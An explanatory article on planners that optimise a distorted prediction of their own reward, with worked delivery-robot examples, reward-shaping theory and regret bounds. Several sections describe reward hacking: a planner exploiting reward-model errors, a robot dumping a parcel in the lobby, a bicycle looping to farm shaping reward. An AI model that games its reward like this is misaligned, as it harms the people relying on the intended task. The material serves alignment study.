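# Planners that optimise a distorted prediction of their own reward

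## What is a distorted prediction of reward, and why would a planner pursue it?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the reward for possible courses of action and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Reward is a number that measures success by some standard, such as points in a game, distance covered by a walking robot, or the approval of a human rater. Planners play chess and Go, control simulated robots, and find routes through mazes from camera images. Researchers study them in the field of model-based reinforcement learning, where they build systems that learn from reward and also learn a model of their surroundings, so that the systems can simulate an action before taking it.

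A planner's predictions of reward contain errors, as all predictions do. These errors matter because the planner acts on its predictions. If it predicts too high a reward for a poor plan, it may carry out that plan. If the same error recurs across many decisions, the planner in effect pursues whatever its faulty predictor rates highly, rather than the reward its designers intended. This worries people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

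### The planning loop

The loop starts from the current state, a description of the situation at one moment. For a robot, the state might include the positions and speeds of its joints and nearby objects. An action is anything the robot can do in one time step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

The planner first generates proposals, which are candidate sequences of actions. It runs each proposal through its world model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the world model with the next action, producing a predicted sequence of states called a rollout. A reward model, which is a learned function that estimates the reward of a state, action or outcome, scores each step of the rollout, and the planner adds up the scores. It then selects a proposal with a high total and acts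 on it. Many planners carry out only the first action, observe the resulting state, and plan again.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) run such a loop on simulated robots. At every control step, their planner draws 256 sequences of 20 actions by adding random noise to the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It simulates each sequence, sums the learned reward over it, and gives it a weight that grows exponentially with that total reward. It then takes the weighted average of the sequences and executes the first action. A temperature setting determines how steeply the weights rise with total reward; when it is near zero, almost all the weight falls on the sequence with the highest total.

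### True return, predicted return, distortion

Suppose a plan p lasts h steps and takes the robot through states s₀, s₁ and so on, with actions a₀, a₁ and so on. Its true return is the total reward, by the intended measure, that it would really earn:

```
J(p) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γʰ V(sₕ)        (sum over t = 0 … h−1)
```

Here r is the intended reward for a single step. V(sₕ) is the reward the robot collects after the plan ends, given the policy it then follows. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return. If outcomes are random, J is the average return over the possible outcomes.

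The planner has no access to J. It computes a predicted return, or score, from learned stand-ins (marked with hats) and sometimes a bonus b:

```
Ĵ(p) = Σ γᵗ r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) + γʰ V̂(ŝₕ) + b(p)
```

The distortion of a plan p is e(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p). Bakshi and Bose define the scorer's error in the same way, except that they first express J in the scorer's units. They do this because their reward models learn from people's comparisons between pairs of clips, and comparisons fix a score only up to its scale and zero point.

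The running example is a delivery robot that has a parcel for an office upstairs and considers three plans. Its predictor gives the correct reward for two of them and overestimates the reward of the other by 8.

| Plan | True return J | Distortion e | Predicted return Ĵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the lift and hand the parcel over | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: take the long ramp and hand it over late | 8 | 0 | 8 |
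| C: leave the parcel in the lobby | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Plan A is the best, beating plan B by 2. The robot leaves the parcel in the lobby anyway, because that plan has the largest number in the last column, 11. Its regret, the true return it loses by not choosing A, is 7. The search code is not at fault, since the robot drew sensible proposals, added correctly and picked the highest total.

Distortion can also make a prediction too low. If the predictor had rated C correctly but underrated A by 3, the scores would have been 7, 8 and 3, and the robot would have taken the ramp, with a regret of 2.

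### Where the distortion comes from

Subtracting J from Ĵ, and adding and subtracting the intended reward of the states that the world model predicts, splits the distortion by origin. For surroundings without randomness the split is exact:

```
e(p) =  Σ γᵗ [ r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(ŝₜ, aₜ) ]      reward model
      + Σ γᵗ [ r(ŝₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ]      world model
      + γʰ [ V̂(ŝₕ) − V(sₕ) ]                value at the end of the rollout
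      + b(p)                                 deliberate bonus
```

The reward model may have learned the wrong cue. If its training examples of successful deliveries all showed a parcel beside a door, it may give the highest score to a parcel beside the lobby door. Some of the error can come from the training data itself. For two simulated walking robots, Bakshi and Bose used labels from crowd workers, who had judged which of two clips showed the better behaviour. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other. In their main experiments, the planner simulates its proposals in the true physics simulator, so the world-model term is zero and any error in judging a plan comes from the reward model.

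An error in the world model can also distort the predicted reward, even when the reward model is flawless. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that someone in the lobby will carry the parcel upstairs. The reward model then correctly rates a future that will not happen.

A rollout has to stop somewhere, and a learned value function V̂ estimates the reward beyond that point. Even in chess, where the true reward is simply who won, a search that stops mid-game must estimate the value of an unfinished position. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a handwritten formula for this, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a neural network. Discounting shrinks errors in V̂ but doesn't remove them. With γ = 0.95 and h = 20 steps, γʰ is about 0.36, so overrating the final state by 22 adds about 8 to the rollout's score. The world model may also predict the wrong final state, in which case its error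 affects this term too.

Unlike the other terms, the bonus is deliberate. A designer might add 8 to plan C because the robot has rarely tried the lobby and could learn something from going. Inflation is any distortion that raises predictions, whether by mistake or on purpose. The selection step receives only the total, so a deliberate 8 affects what the robot does next in the same way as a mistaken one.

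### Why the planner follows the score

A planner cannot check the real reward of each plan before choosing one, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agents he describes learn a world model, a reward model and a value function, and they learn about the true reward only by receiving it. They cannot apply the true reward function to an imagined situation, much as a person finds out whether a film is worth seeing twice by watching it again. They therefore have to compare plans using a learned estimate. Byrnes concludes that an agent which plans ahead is trying to do something, but generally not to maximise its reward signal.

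*AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a hand-written utility function would require. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Another version of the post, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), writes the planning loop as a few lines of Python, one of which calls a utility function that returns a number for any imagined future. The rest of the loop depends on that call, and for most goals nobody could write the function.

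The post's test case is a machine meant to maximise the number of paperclips in the far future. If its utility function is defined over its observations, the machine does best by staring at paperclips, since looking away to make more lowers the score. If the function is defined over the machine's internal model of the world, the designers must understand in advance how a future system will represent paperclips, and the function stops working when that representation changes. So the system has to learn its utility function from examples, and the learned version will be wrong in some cases.

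The post argues that when the world model or reward model is imperfect, "the planner effectively acts as an adversary to the reward model". It steers towards situations unlike the training data, where the model mistakenly predicts high reward, often because this is easier than solving the task. The planner can exploit an imperfect world model in the same way even if the utility function is perfect.

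The planner searches for plans with a high predicted reward, Ĵ = J + e, where J is the true reward and e is the prediction error. This search favours high J and high e alike, and if e varies much more than J across the proposals, a top score is more likely to reflect a large e. Drawing more proposals gives more chances for a plan with a large error to score highest. "Adversary" is therefore a figure of speech, since all this can happen without the planner representing its reward model or aiming to deceive it, and without a second, scheming agent hidden inside the world model. How often exploiting the model is easier than doing the job depends on the task, and the post reports no experiment on this.

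*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. Its planner minimises predicted cost instead of maximising predicted reward. The predicted cost is the true cost minus what the paper calls optimism, which is the distortion e. The planner repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. That direction is the sum of one that lowers the true cost and one that raises optimism, and the procedure doesn't separate them.

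Liu and colleagues stopped the planner at several stages in 720 situations, carried out the plan it had at each stage, and compared the predicted distance from the goal with the robot's actual final distance. The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The early adjustments helped, but most of the later ones improved only the prediction. The result comes from one trained model in one maze and concerns progress over a few steps, so it shows that the mechanism operates, but not how common it is.

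Learning can undo some of this. Byrnes pictures the learning rule as a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires: if the agent gave a situation 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon brings the two closer together. A delivery robot that expects 11 from the lobby and receives 3 would likewise lower its forecast for plan C. But the correction arrives after the parcel is already in the lobby, and a robot whose training ended before deployment never makes it. Underrated plans are harder to repair, because the robot does not try them and so never finds out. The Conjecture post describes an extreme case in which an agent that starts out badly learns to predict low reward for everything and sticks to the poor actions it knows. (All of this treats the predictor as something the planner's actions leave alone, apart from honest feedback. A planner that can influence its own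 predictor has further options.)

### A wrong forecast or the wrong reward

The robot in the table predicts the intended reward badly, but a different robot could predict its reward perfectly and still have the wrong reward. Suppose its designers reward it for scanning the parcel at any door in the building, and plans A, B and C really do earn 10, 8 and 11 under that scheme. This scheme is a proxy reward, a reward function that the robot optimises in place of the intended one. This robot also leaves the parcel in the lobby, because that plan earns the most.

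Because J stands for return by the intended measure, e covers both failures:

```
e = (Ĵ − J_proxy) + (J_proxy − J)
```

For plan C, the forecasting robot has 8 in the left bracket and 0 in the right, since its proxy is the intended reward. The other robot has 0 in the left bracket and 8 in the right. Both robots pass the same three scores to the selection step, so they make the same choice, and an observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone.

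The difficulty isn't limited to these two robots. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any course of events an agent chooses fits a consistent ranking of preferences that places it above the rejected ones. An observer could therefore interpret either robot as preferring lobbies. The Conjecture post suggests that exploitation would at least look odd, because a planner that overfits to noise in its reward model would act incoherently, which would limit the harm it could do. A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* replies that the best decisions under any utility function are coherent, however broken the function, so the agent would remain competent while "seeking some bizarre goal". Which of them is right probably depends on how stable the distortion is. The robot will behave consistently if plan C gets the same extra 8 every morning, but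 it may well dither if the extra 8 moves from plan to plan each time it replans.

Carrying out the plan distinguishes the two cases if somebody records the reward signal. Both robots expect 11, but the one with the bad forecast receives 3, while the one with the bad proxy receives 11. Only a person who knows what the delivery was for will notice the second robot's failure. Training on prediction errors can therefore repair the forecast but not the proxy, which produces no prediction error here. Byrnes draws a roughly similar distinction in *Foom & Doom 2*, where the main ways for alignment to fail are badly coded reward functions and goals that generalise in unintended ways.

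The distinction is less clear when the reward model is the only statement of what people want, as it is for a robot that learns from human comparisons and never receives a separate reward. Bakshi and Bose checked their scorer against 100 pairs of proposals ranked by true return. Nobody can look up the true return for a deployed robot, so a person would have to rank the pairs. Bakshi and Bose warn that the check cannot detect a bias the scorer shares with that person.

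## Which distortions leave the planner's choice unchanged?

A planner compares plans, so a distortion can alter its choice only by altering a comparison. For two plans p and q, subtracting one predicted return from the other gives:

```
Ĵ(p) − Ĵ(q) = [J(p) − J(q)] + [e(p) − e(q)]
```

If both plans have the same distortion, the second bracket is zero and the planner ranks them correctly. Suppose the delivery robot's predictor overestimates every plan's reward by 1,000. The lift, the ramp and the lobby then score 1,010, 1,008 and 1,003. The robot still takes the lift, which is the best plan, so its regret is zero even though its forecast is about a hundred times too high.

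Multiplying every total by the same positive number is also harmless. With a factor of 50 the scores become 500, 400 and 150. The distortions now differ a great deal between plans, but they grow in step with the true return, so they widen each gap without reversing it. Any prediction of the form Ĵ = cJ + k, with c positive, therefore leads to the same choice as J. (A negative c would turn the whole ranking upside down.)

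The constant k must be added to the score of every option, including doing nothing. If staying on the charger has a fixed score of 0 and every delivery has 1,000 added to its score, the robot will make deliveries that are actually worth −5.

Some planners, such as Bakshi and Bose's, blend their proposals using exponential weights instead of picking one. A shift still has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. A change of scale keeps the order of the weights but changes their ratios, as a change of temperature would. At a temperature of 2, the lift gets about 2.7 times the ramp's weight. Doubling all the scores raises that to about 7.4 times.

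### A bonus for every step

A constant added to each step, unlike one added to each plan, can change the planner's choice when plans differ in length. Suppose the predictor adds 1 per step, and the robot compares a 2-step plan worth 10 with a 6-step plan worth 8. The short plan scores 12 and the long one 14, so the robot takes the long one and gets 2 less reward. Because the long plan has four extra steps and is worth 2 less, any bonus above 0.5 per step changes the choice. A penalty per step favours shorter plans instead. At −1 per step, a 6-step plan worth 10 scores 4 and loses to a 2-step plan worth 8, which scores 6.

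A constant per-step bonus leaves the planner's choice unchanged when all plans have the same length, because it adds the same total to each. The same is true when every plan runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, since a bonus of b per step then adds b/(1 − γ) to each plan. The bonus can change the choice when some plans can end early. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions generated by large language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer routes or delay the finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate like this, but it can still change which plan scores highest.

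A bonus for progress can be worse than a bonus for time. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward design, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each forward-and-back pair gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect more than 100 points by repeating this pair and never reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

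### When the planner averages over chances

A distortion can change some rewards more than others and still preserve their order. Suppose a predictor replaces each outcome's true value x with u(x), which always increases with x. If the planner knows exactly what each plan will bring, its choice stays the same, because the plan with the largest x also has the largest u(x).

A distortion that preserves the order of outcomes can still change the planner's choice when the planner averages over several possible outcomes. Suppose the main lift is out of service, and the robot can take either a ramp, which is certain to earn 8, or an unreliable service lift, which earns 10 with a 90% chance and 0 if it gets stuck. The service lift earns 9 on average. If the predictor scores 10 as 8.5 but leaves 8 and 0 unchanged, the three outcomes keep their order, but the service lift's average falls to 7.65 and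 the robot takes the ramp.

A lottery's average reward depends on the gaps between outcomes, and u can change those gaps without changing the order. Only a straight line, u(x) = cx + k with c positive, preserves the planner's choice among all lotteries. If u bends anywhere, there are three outcomes for which the middle one has the same true value as some gamble between the outer two, but the gamble scores higher or lower under u. A slight change in the odds can then make the option with the higher score truly worse, and the planner still chooses it.

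Probabilities can be distorted as well as rewards. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) ask when the best policy in a world with both distortions is also the best policy in the real one. They take their distortion functions from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. The function u distorts rewards without reversing their order, and w distorts probabilities but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

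For a single step, they prove that the two policies are the same. The proof gives each action one known reward, so it repeats the earlier argument about outcomes that are certain. It doesn't cover a one-off choice between gambles, which can go wrong, as the ramp and service lift examples show.

They also prove that the policies coincide over any number of steps if the world has only two states. The proof assumes that no reward arrives before the last step. Actions then differ only in their chance of leading to the better state, and w preserves the order of those chances. Without this assumption, the policies can differ. Suppose the two states are worth 10 and 0. One action gives no immediate reward and reaches the better state half the time, while another gives an immediate reward of −1 and reaches it 70% of the time. The actions are worth 5 and 6. If w leaves 50% unchanged but lowers 70%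 to 58%, they appear to be worth 5 and 4.8, which reverses the choice.

With three states and two steps, the guarantee fails even if the planner perceives every reward correctly. Lee and colleagues show that a probability weighting w preserves the best policy for all possible rewards only if it leaves every probability unchanged, w(p) = p. Their insurance example is a case of this. A person faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can pay 15 to avoid it. Going uninsured costs 10 on average, so it is the better choice, but the person will buy the insurance if they perceive the 1% as more than 1.5%. The paper is mainly about the opposite error, in which people treat a rare disaster as impossible. If the premium were 5, insurance would be worth buying, but someone who perceived the 1% as 0.4% would go without it.

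Lee and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy between the two policies grows with the number of states and the length of the horizon, but their three theorems show only that a discrepancy becomes possible at three states and two steps. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a gap remains between the perceived and the real value of a policy however much data the person collects. But this gap could be the same for every policy, in which case it would not change any decision.

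### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards, like the bicycle's 3 points, to guide a system towards its goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of shaping in which the added rewards can vary from step to step without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

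Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up as follows:

```
  [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]
= γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)
```

The Φ term for each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum over h steps is γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀). If the plan never ends, the γʰ term shrinks to zero as h grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the plan ends in a terminal state, from which no further action is possible, the designer sets Φ to 0 there. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left. All the plans under comparison start from the current state s₀, so they all receive the same constant. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel in every possible sequence of states and therefore in the average.

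For the bicycle, the designer can give each position a potential 3 higher than the one behind it. A step forward then earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so riding out and back gains nothing.

With discounting, a loop can still look profitable. If γ = 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10, standing still there earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, like the bonus that misled the delivery robot. Over an unlimited future, those rewards have a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A plan that steps straight to a goal with potential 0 earns the same total at once, 0 + 10 = 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

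Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Their result concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so a particular error may still do no harm in a particular building. For example, if the robot overrated the lobby by 3 instead of 8, the lobby would score 6 and the robot would still take the lift. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

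### Rollouts that stop early

The argument for potential-based shaping holds only if the last term, γʰΦ(s_h), vanishes or is the same for every plan. This condition generally fails when a planner cuts its rollouts short, because different plans stop in different states.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer gives the lobby a potential of 22 and every other place a potential of 0. With 20-step rollouts and γ = 0.95, as before, the lobby plan has a leftover of about 8, and the robot again leaves the parcel in the lobby, even though the designer has followed the shaping formula exactly.

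The robot would get the same 8 from a value function that overrated the lobby by 22. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove the equivalence in general. For a planner with a fixed horizon, adding potential-based rewards changes each plan's score by the same amount as adding Φ to the value of its last state, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. These rewards therefore don't change the order of two plans of equal length that end in the same state, whatever route they take.

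*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the planner looks ahead all the way to real end states. One end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the planner chooses the end state with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

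The leftover matters less in longer rollouts. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, where the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With the same γ, the leftover could still be 82% after 20 steps.

The same paper includes a case that would mislead a planner with a very short horizon. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, and both the goal and a patch of lava end the episode. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. A step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the 0 that terminal states must have. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. But a planner that looked only one step ahead would compare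 0.12 with 0.5 and choose the lava, unless the penalty for dying outweighed the difference.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever a trajectory stops, even if other trajectories pass through that state. This applies to planners' simulated trajectories too. In the lava example, the step forward would then earn 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the step into the lava. Another remedy is for the planner to add a value for the last state that correctly counts future shaping rewards. That value equals V − Φ, and the −Φ cancels the leftover potential.

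With either remedy, an exact planner makes the same choice as it would without shaping, so the shaping can't guide it. Designers sometimes want the leftover for that reason. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) tested shaping on planners with short horizons in POMDPs, which are decision problems where the planner can't fully observe the state. Their simulated agent earned 10 for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for a bad one and earned 10 for leaving the grid. Without shaping, the planner tended to take the certain 10 and leave. A potential that discouraged leaving before the agent was sure about the rocks produced much higher true reward, and none of the three potentials they tried did significantly worse than no shaping.

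The unshaped planner's score was already distorted in this case, because it counted all reward beyond its horizon as zero. The potential offset part of that error. Ideally, Φ equals the true value of continuing from each state, which makes the correction exact for a planner that computes its averages in full, as Sorg and colleagues note. A poorly chosen potential, such as the 22 assigned to the lobby, adds another error.

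### Average error and differences in error

A predictor's average error can obscure the differences in error between plans, which are what affect the choice. Suppose one predictor overrates all three of the delivery robot's plans by 1,000, while another underrates the lift by 1.5, overrates the ramp by 1.5 and gets the lobby right. The average error is 1,000 for the first predictor and zero for the second. With the first predictor, the robot still takes the lift, which is the best plan. With the second, it scores the lift at 8.5 and the ramp at 9.5, so it takes the ramp and loses 2 units of reward. Even if we average the sizes of the errors so that they can't cancel, the second predictor has an average error of only 1, compared with 1,000 for the first, despite leading to the worse choice.

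The second predictor leads the robot to choose a worse plan because its errors on the two leading plans differ by 3, while the margin between those plans is only 2. If the errors had differed by 1, the robot would have taken the lift.

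## Why can a small bias leave the preferred direction intact?

Errors change the choice only when they differ between plans by at least the margin. A designer who knows how large the errors can get may therefore be able to prove that they won't change the choice, without knowing the exact errors.

When a planner chooses a quantity such as a speed, or improves a policy in many small steps, almost any bias shifts the result a little. A designer can sometimes prove that the planner still moves towards better options and ends up close to the best one.

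### Separate plans

Suppose every predicted return is within ε of the true return. Let p\* be the best plan and p the plan with the highest score. Then:

```
J(p*) − J(p) = [Ĵ(p*) − Ĵ(p)] + [e(p) − e(p*)]
             ≤        0        +       2ε
```

The first bracket can't be positive, because p has the highest score. The second is largest when the predictor overrates p by ε and underrates p\* by ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. If the margin is larger than 2ε, any plan other than p\* would give a regret of more than 2ε, so the planner must choose p\*.

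The delivery robot's plans are worth 10 for taking the lift, 8 for taking the ramp and 3 for leaving the parcel in the lobby. Its margin is 2, so it takes the lift whenever every error is below 1. With errors of exactly 1, the lift and the ramp could tie at 9. With errors of up to 1.5, the robot may take the ramp and lose 2, which is within the limit of 3. Leaving the parcel in the lobby would lose 7, so that becomes possible only when errors reach 3.5.

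If the distortion is pure inflation, every error lies between 0 and some maximum δ. The second bracket is at most δ, so δ replaces 2ε throughout, and the robot is safe with any inflation below 2. In the original example, the predictor inflated the lobby by 8, so the robot's regret could be at most 8, and it lost 7. The same reasoning works for any errors whose largest and smallest values differ by δ. For example, errors between 1,000 and 1,001.5 differ by at most 1.5, so the robot stays in the lift.

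A designer can also use the inequality to decide which plans to check. The best plan's score is never more than 2ε below the top score, so any plan that scores lower than that can't be the best. If the robot's scores are 8.5, 9.5 and 3 and the errors are at most 1.5, the cut-off is 6.5, and only the lift and the ramp remain. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses a version of this argument to shorten the list of actions that a learner with a roughly correct model still has to try.

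A limit on the error in each step's reward gives a limit on the error in the total. If the reward model is off by at most 0.05 per step and γ = 0.95, the discounted total over an unlimited future is off by at most 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such a limit exists for every standard measure of the size of the difference between two reward functions, and derives a regret bound from it. A planner that consults a faulty value function at every step can lose more, because it can make a mistake each time. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) limits this loss to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 38ε when γ = 0.95.

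All of this assumes that ε covers every plan the planner could choose, which tests rarely establish. If the designers had tested the original predictor only on lifts and ramps, they would have found no error, although it was wrong by 8 about the lobby. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies this problem for learned world models by comparing their predictions with those of an ideal predictor. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the square root of the model's excess error on its training data. The other is the probability that the policy leads into situations that the training data rarely covered. A low training error does not reduce this probability, and a planner that searches for high predictions may well pick a policy for which it is large.

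The guarantee that the choice stays the same also needs a margin between the best policy and the next best, and some problems have none. If the robot may choose at random between plans, it can take the lift 99% of the time and the ramp otherwise, which is worth 9.98. Taking the ramp less often brings the value arbitrarily close to 10, the value of always taking the lift, so there is no next-best policy. The regret limit of 2ε still holds.

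Mistakes also lose the least reward when options are nearly tied. Suppose a robot makes many decisions a day, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 10. If its errors are at most 0.1, it can choose wrongly only when the margin is 0.2 or less. That is 2% of decisions, and each mistake loses at most 0.2, so the average loss is at most 0.004. With errors of up to 1, it can choose wrongly in 20% of decisions and lose up to 2 each time, so the bound on the average loss is 0.4, a hundred times higher for ten times the error. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the general version. If the share of decisions with a margin below t is at most proportional to t^α, and errors are at most ε, then the average loss, or regret, is at most proportional to ε^(1+α). An even spread of margins corresponds to α = 1.

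### Choices on a smooth scale

Suppose the robot chooses its speed, x metres per second. Driving slowly makes it late, and driving fast shakes the parcel. Its true return, relative to the ideal trip, is J(x) = −(x − 2)², so the best speed is 2. The predictor adds a bias of 0.2x, perhaps because the fast trips in its training data happened to go well.

The predicted return is highest where its slope is zero, which means −2(x − 2) + 0.2 = 0, or x = 2.1. Driving at 2.1 instead of 2 lowers the actual return by (0.1)² = 0.01. If the bias is 2x instead of 0.2x, the robot drives at 3 and the actual return falls by 1, so a bias ten times as large reduces it by a hundred times as much.

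The loss grows this way because J is flat at its peak. For a J with curvature k, meaning that its slope changes by k for each unit of x, a bias with slope b has the following effect:

```
J(x) = −(k/2)(x − x*)²        e(x) = bx
slope of Ĵ:  −k(x − x*) + b = 0     so   x = x* + b/k
loss:        (k/2)(b/k)²            =    b²/(2k)
```

In the speed example, k is 2, so the loss is b²/4. The shift is proportional to the bias, and the loss is proportional to the square of the shift.

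The bias can also be curved. Suppose J's curvature is at least k everywhere and the bias's slope is never steeper than b. At the speed the planner chooses, the two slopes cancel, so J's slope there is at most b. J's slope grows by at least k with each unit of distance from x\*, so the chosen speed is within b/k of x\*, and the loss is again at most b²/(2k).

The margin argument gives a much weaker result here. Speeds just above 2 are almost as good as 2, so there is no margin, and the argument can only put an upper limit on the regret. For speeds between 0 and 4, the bias of 0.2x ranges from 0 to 0.8, so that limit is 0.8, while the actual regret is 0.01.

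The smooth argument depends on curvature. If speed mattered less and the true return were −0.01(x − 2)², the same bias of 0.2x would move the best-scoring speed from 2 to 12 and lower the true return by 1. The argument also assumes that J has a single peak. Suppose it had another, equally curved peak at a speed of 6, where the return was 0.5 lower. The bias adds 0.8 more at 6 than at 2, so the robot would choose a speed near the worse peak and lose about 0.5.

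### The direction of improvement

Many planners and learning algorithms don't jump straight to the highest score. They start somewhere and take small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient of the score. Write the predicted return as Ĵ = J + εB, where B is a bias of fixed shape and ε is now its strength. The planner steps along ∇J + ε∇B, and a small enough step changes the true return in proportion to:

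```
∇J · (∇J + ε∇B) = |∇J|² + ε ∇J·∇B
                ≥ |∇J| ( |∇J| − ε|∇B| )
```

The last line is positive whenever ε|∇B| is smaller than |∇J|. Adding a shorter vector to a longer one turns it by less than 90°, so the sum still points uphill on J. If ε∇B is half as long as ∇J, the sum is at most 30° away from ∇J, and moving along it raises J at least 87% as fast per unit of distance as moving along ∇J would.

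In the speed example, J's slope has magnitude 2|x − 2| and the bias has a slope of 0.2. The guarantee fails only within 0.1 of the best speed, where the robot has at most 0.01 of true return left to gain. If the robot starts at a standstill, its steps raise the true return until it reaches a speed of 2. Between 2 and 2.1, further steps raise the score but lower the true return, and the robot stops at 2.1. With the bias of 2x, the guarantee fails within 1 of the best speed, where the robot may have as much as 1 left to gain.

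On a landscape with a single, curved peak, the quadratic argument applies again, because the true slope is small only near the top. On other landscapes the slope can be small far from the top. For example, if the robot earns nothing until it hands over the parcel, small changes to a failing plan leave J at zero, so even a tiny bias determines the direction. Liu and colleagues' planner made most of its real progress in the early adjustments, as the argument predicts if the bias takes over once the easy gains are gone. They didn't measure the two slopes separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

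### Policies as points of a polytope

In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, a small bias may leave the best policy unchanged even if the true return has no curvature. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why with a geometric argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits weighted less according to the discount factor. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

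A policy's frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never acts at random. With 3 states and 2 actions, the polytope is three-dimensional and 8 deterministic policies span it. A reward function is an arrow in the same space, and the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in the arrow's direction. There is always a corner at this furthest distance. If several corners tie, every point on the edge or face they span is equally far.

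The delivery robot has one decision and three plans, so its polytope is a triangle with the lift, the ramp and the lobby at the corners. A policy that picks each plan a third of the time is the point in the middle. Subtracting the average of the three rewards from each of them gives the reward's direction within the triangle, so (10, 8, 3) becomes (3, 1, −4). This removes the part of the reward that can't affect the choice. In larger problems, Karwowski and colleagues remove that part by projecting the reward onto the space that the polytope occupies, which also cancels potential-based shaping.

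They then measure the difference between two reward functions by the angle between the projected arrows. They prove that the angle is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. For the robot, some possible predictors compare with the true reward as follows:

| Scores for lift, ramp, lobby | Angle to the true reward | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6 | 14° | lift |
| 8.5, 9.5, 3 | 24° | ramp |
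| 10, 8, 9 | 74° | lift |
| 7, 10, 7 | 76° | ramp |
| 10, 8, 11 | 123° | lobby |

If a predictor is within 16° of the true reward, it still ranks the lift highest. Beyond 16°, the result depends on the direction of the error. The error in the third row affects a plan that was far behind, so the lift is still chosen at an angle of 74°, but an angle of 24° towards the ramp is enough to change the choice.

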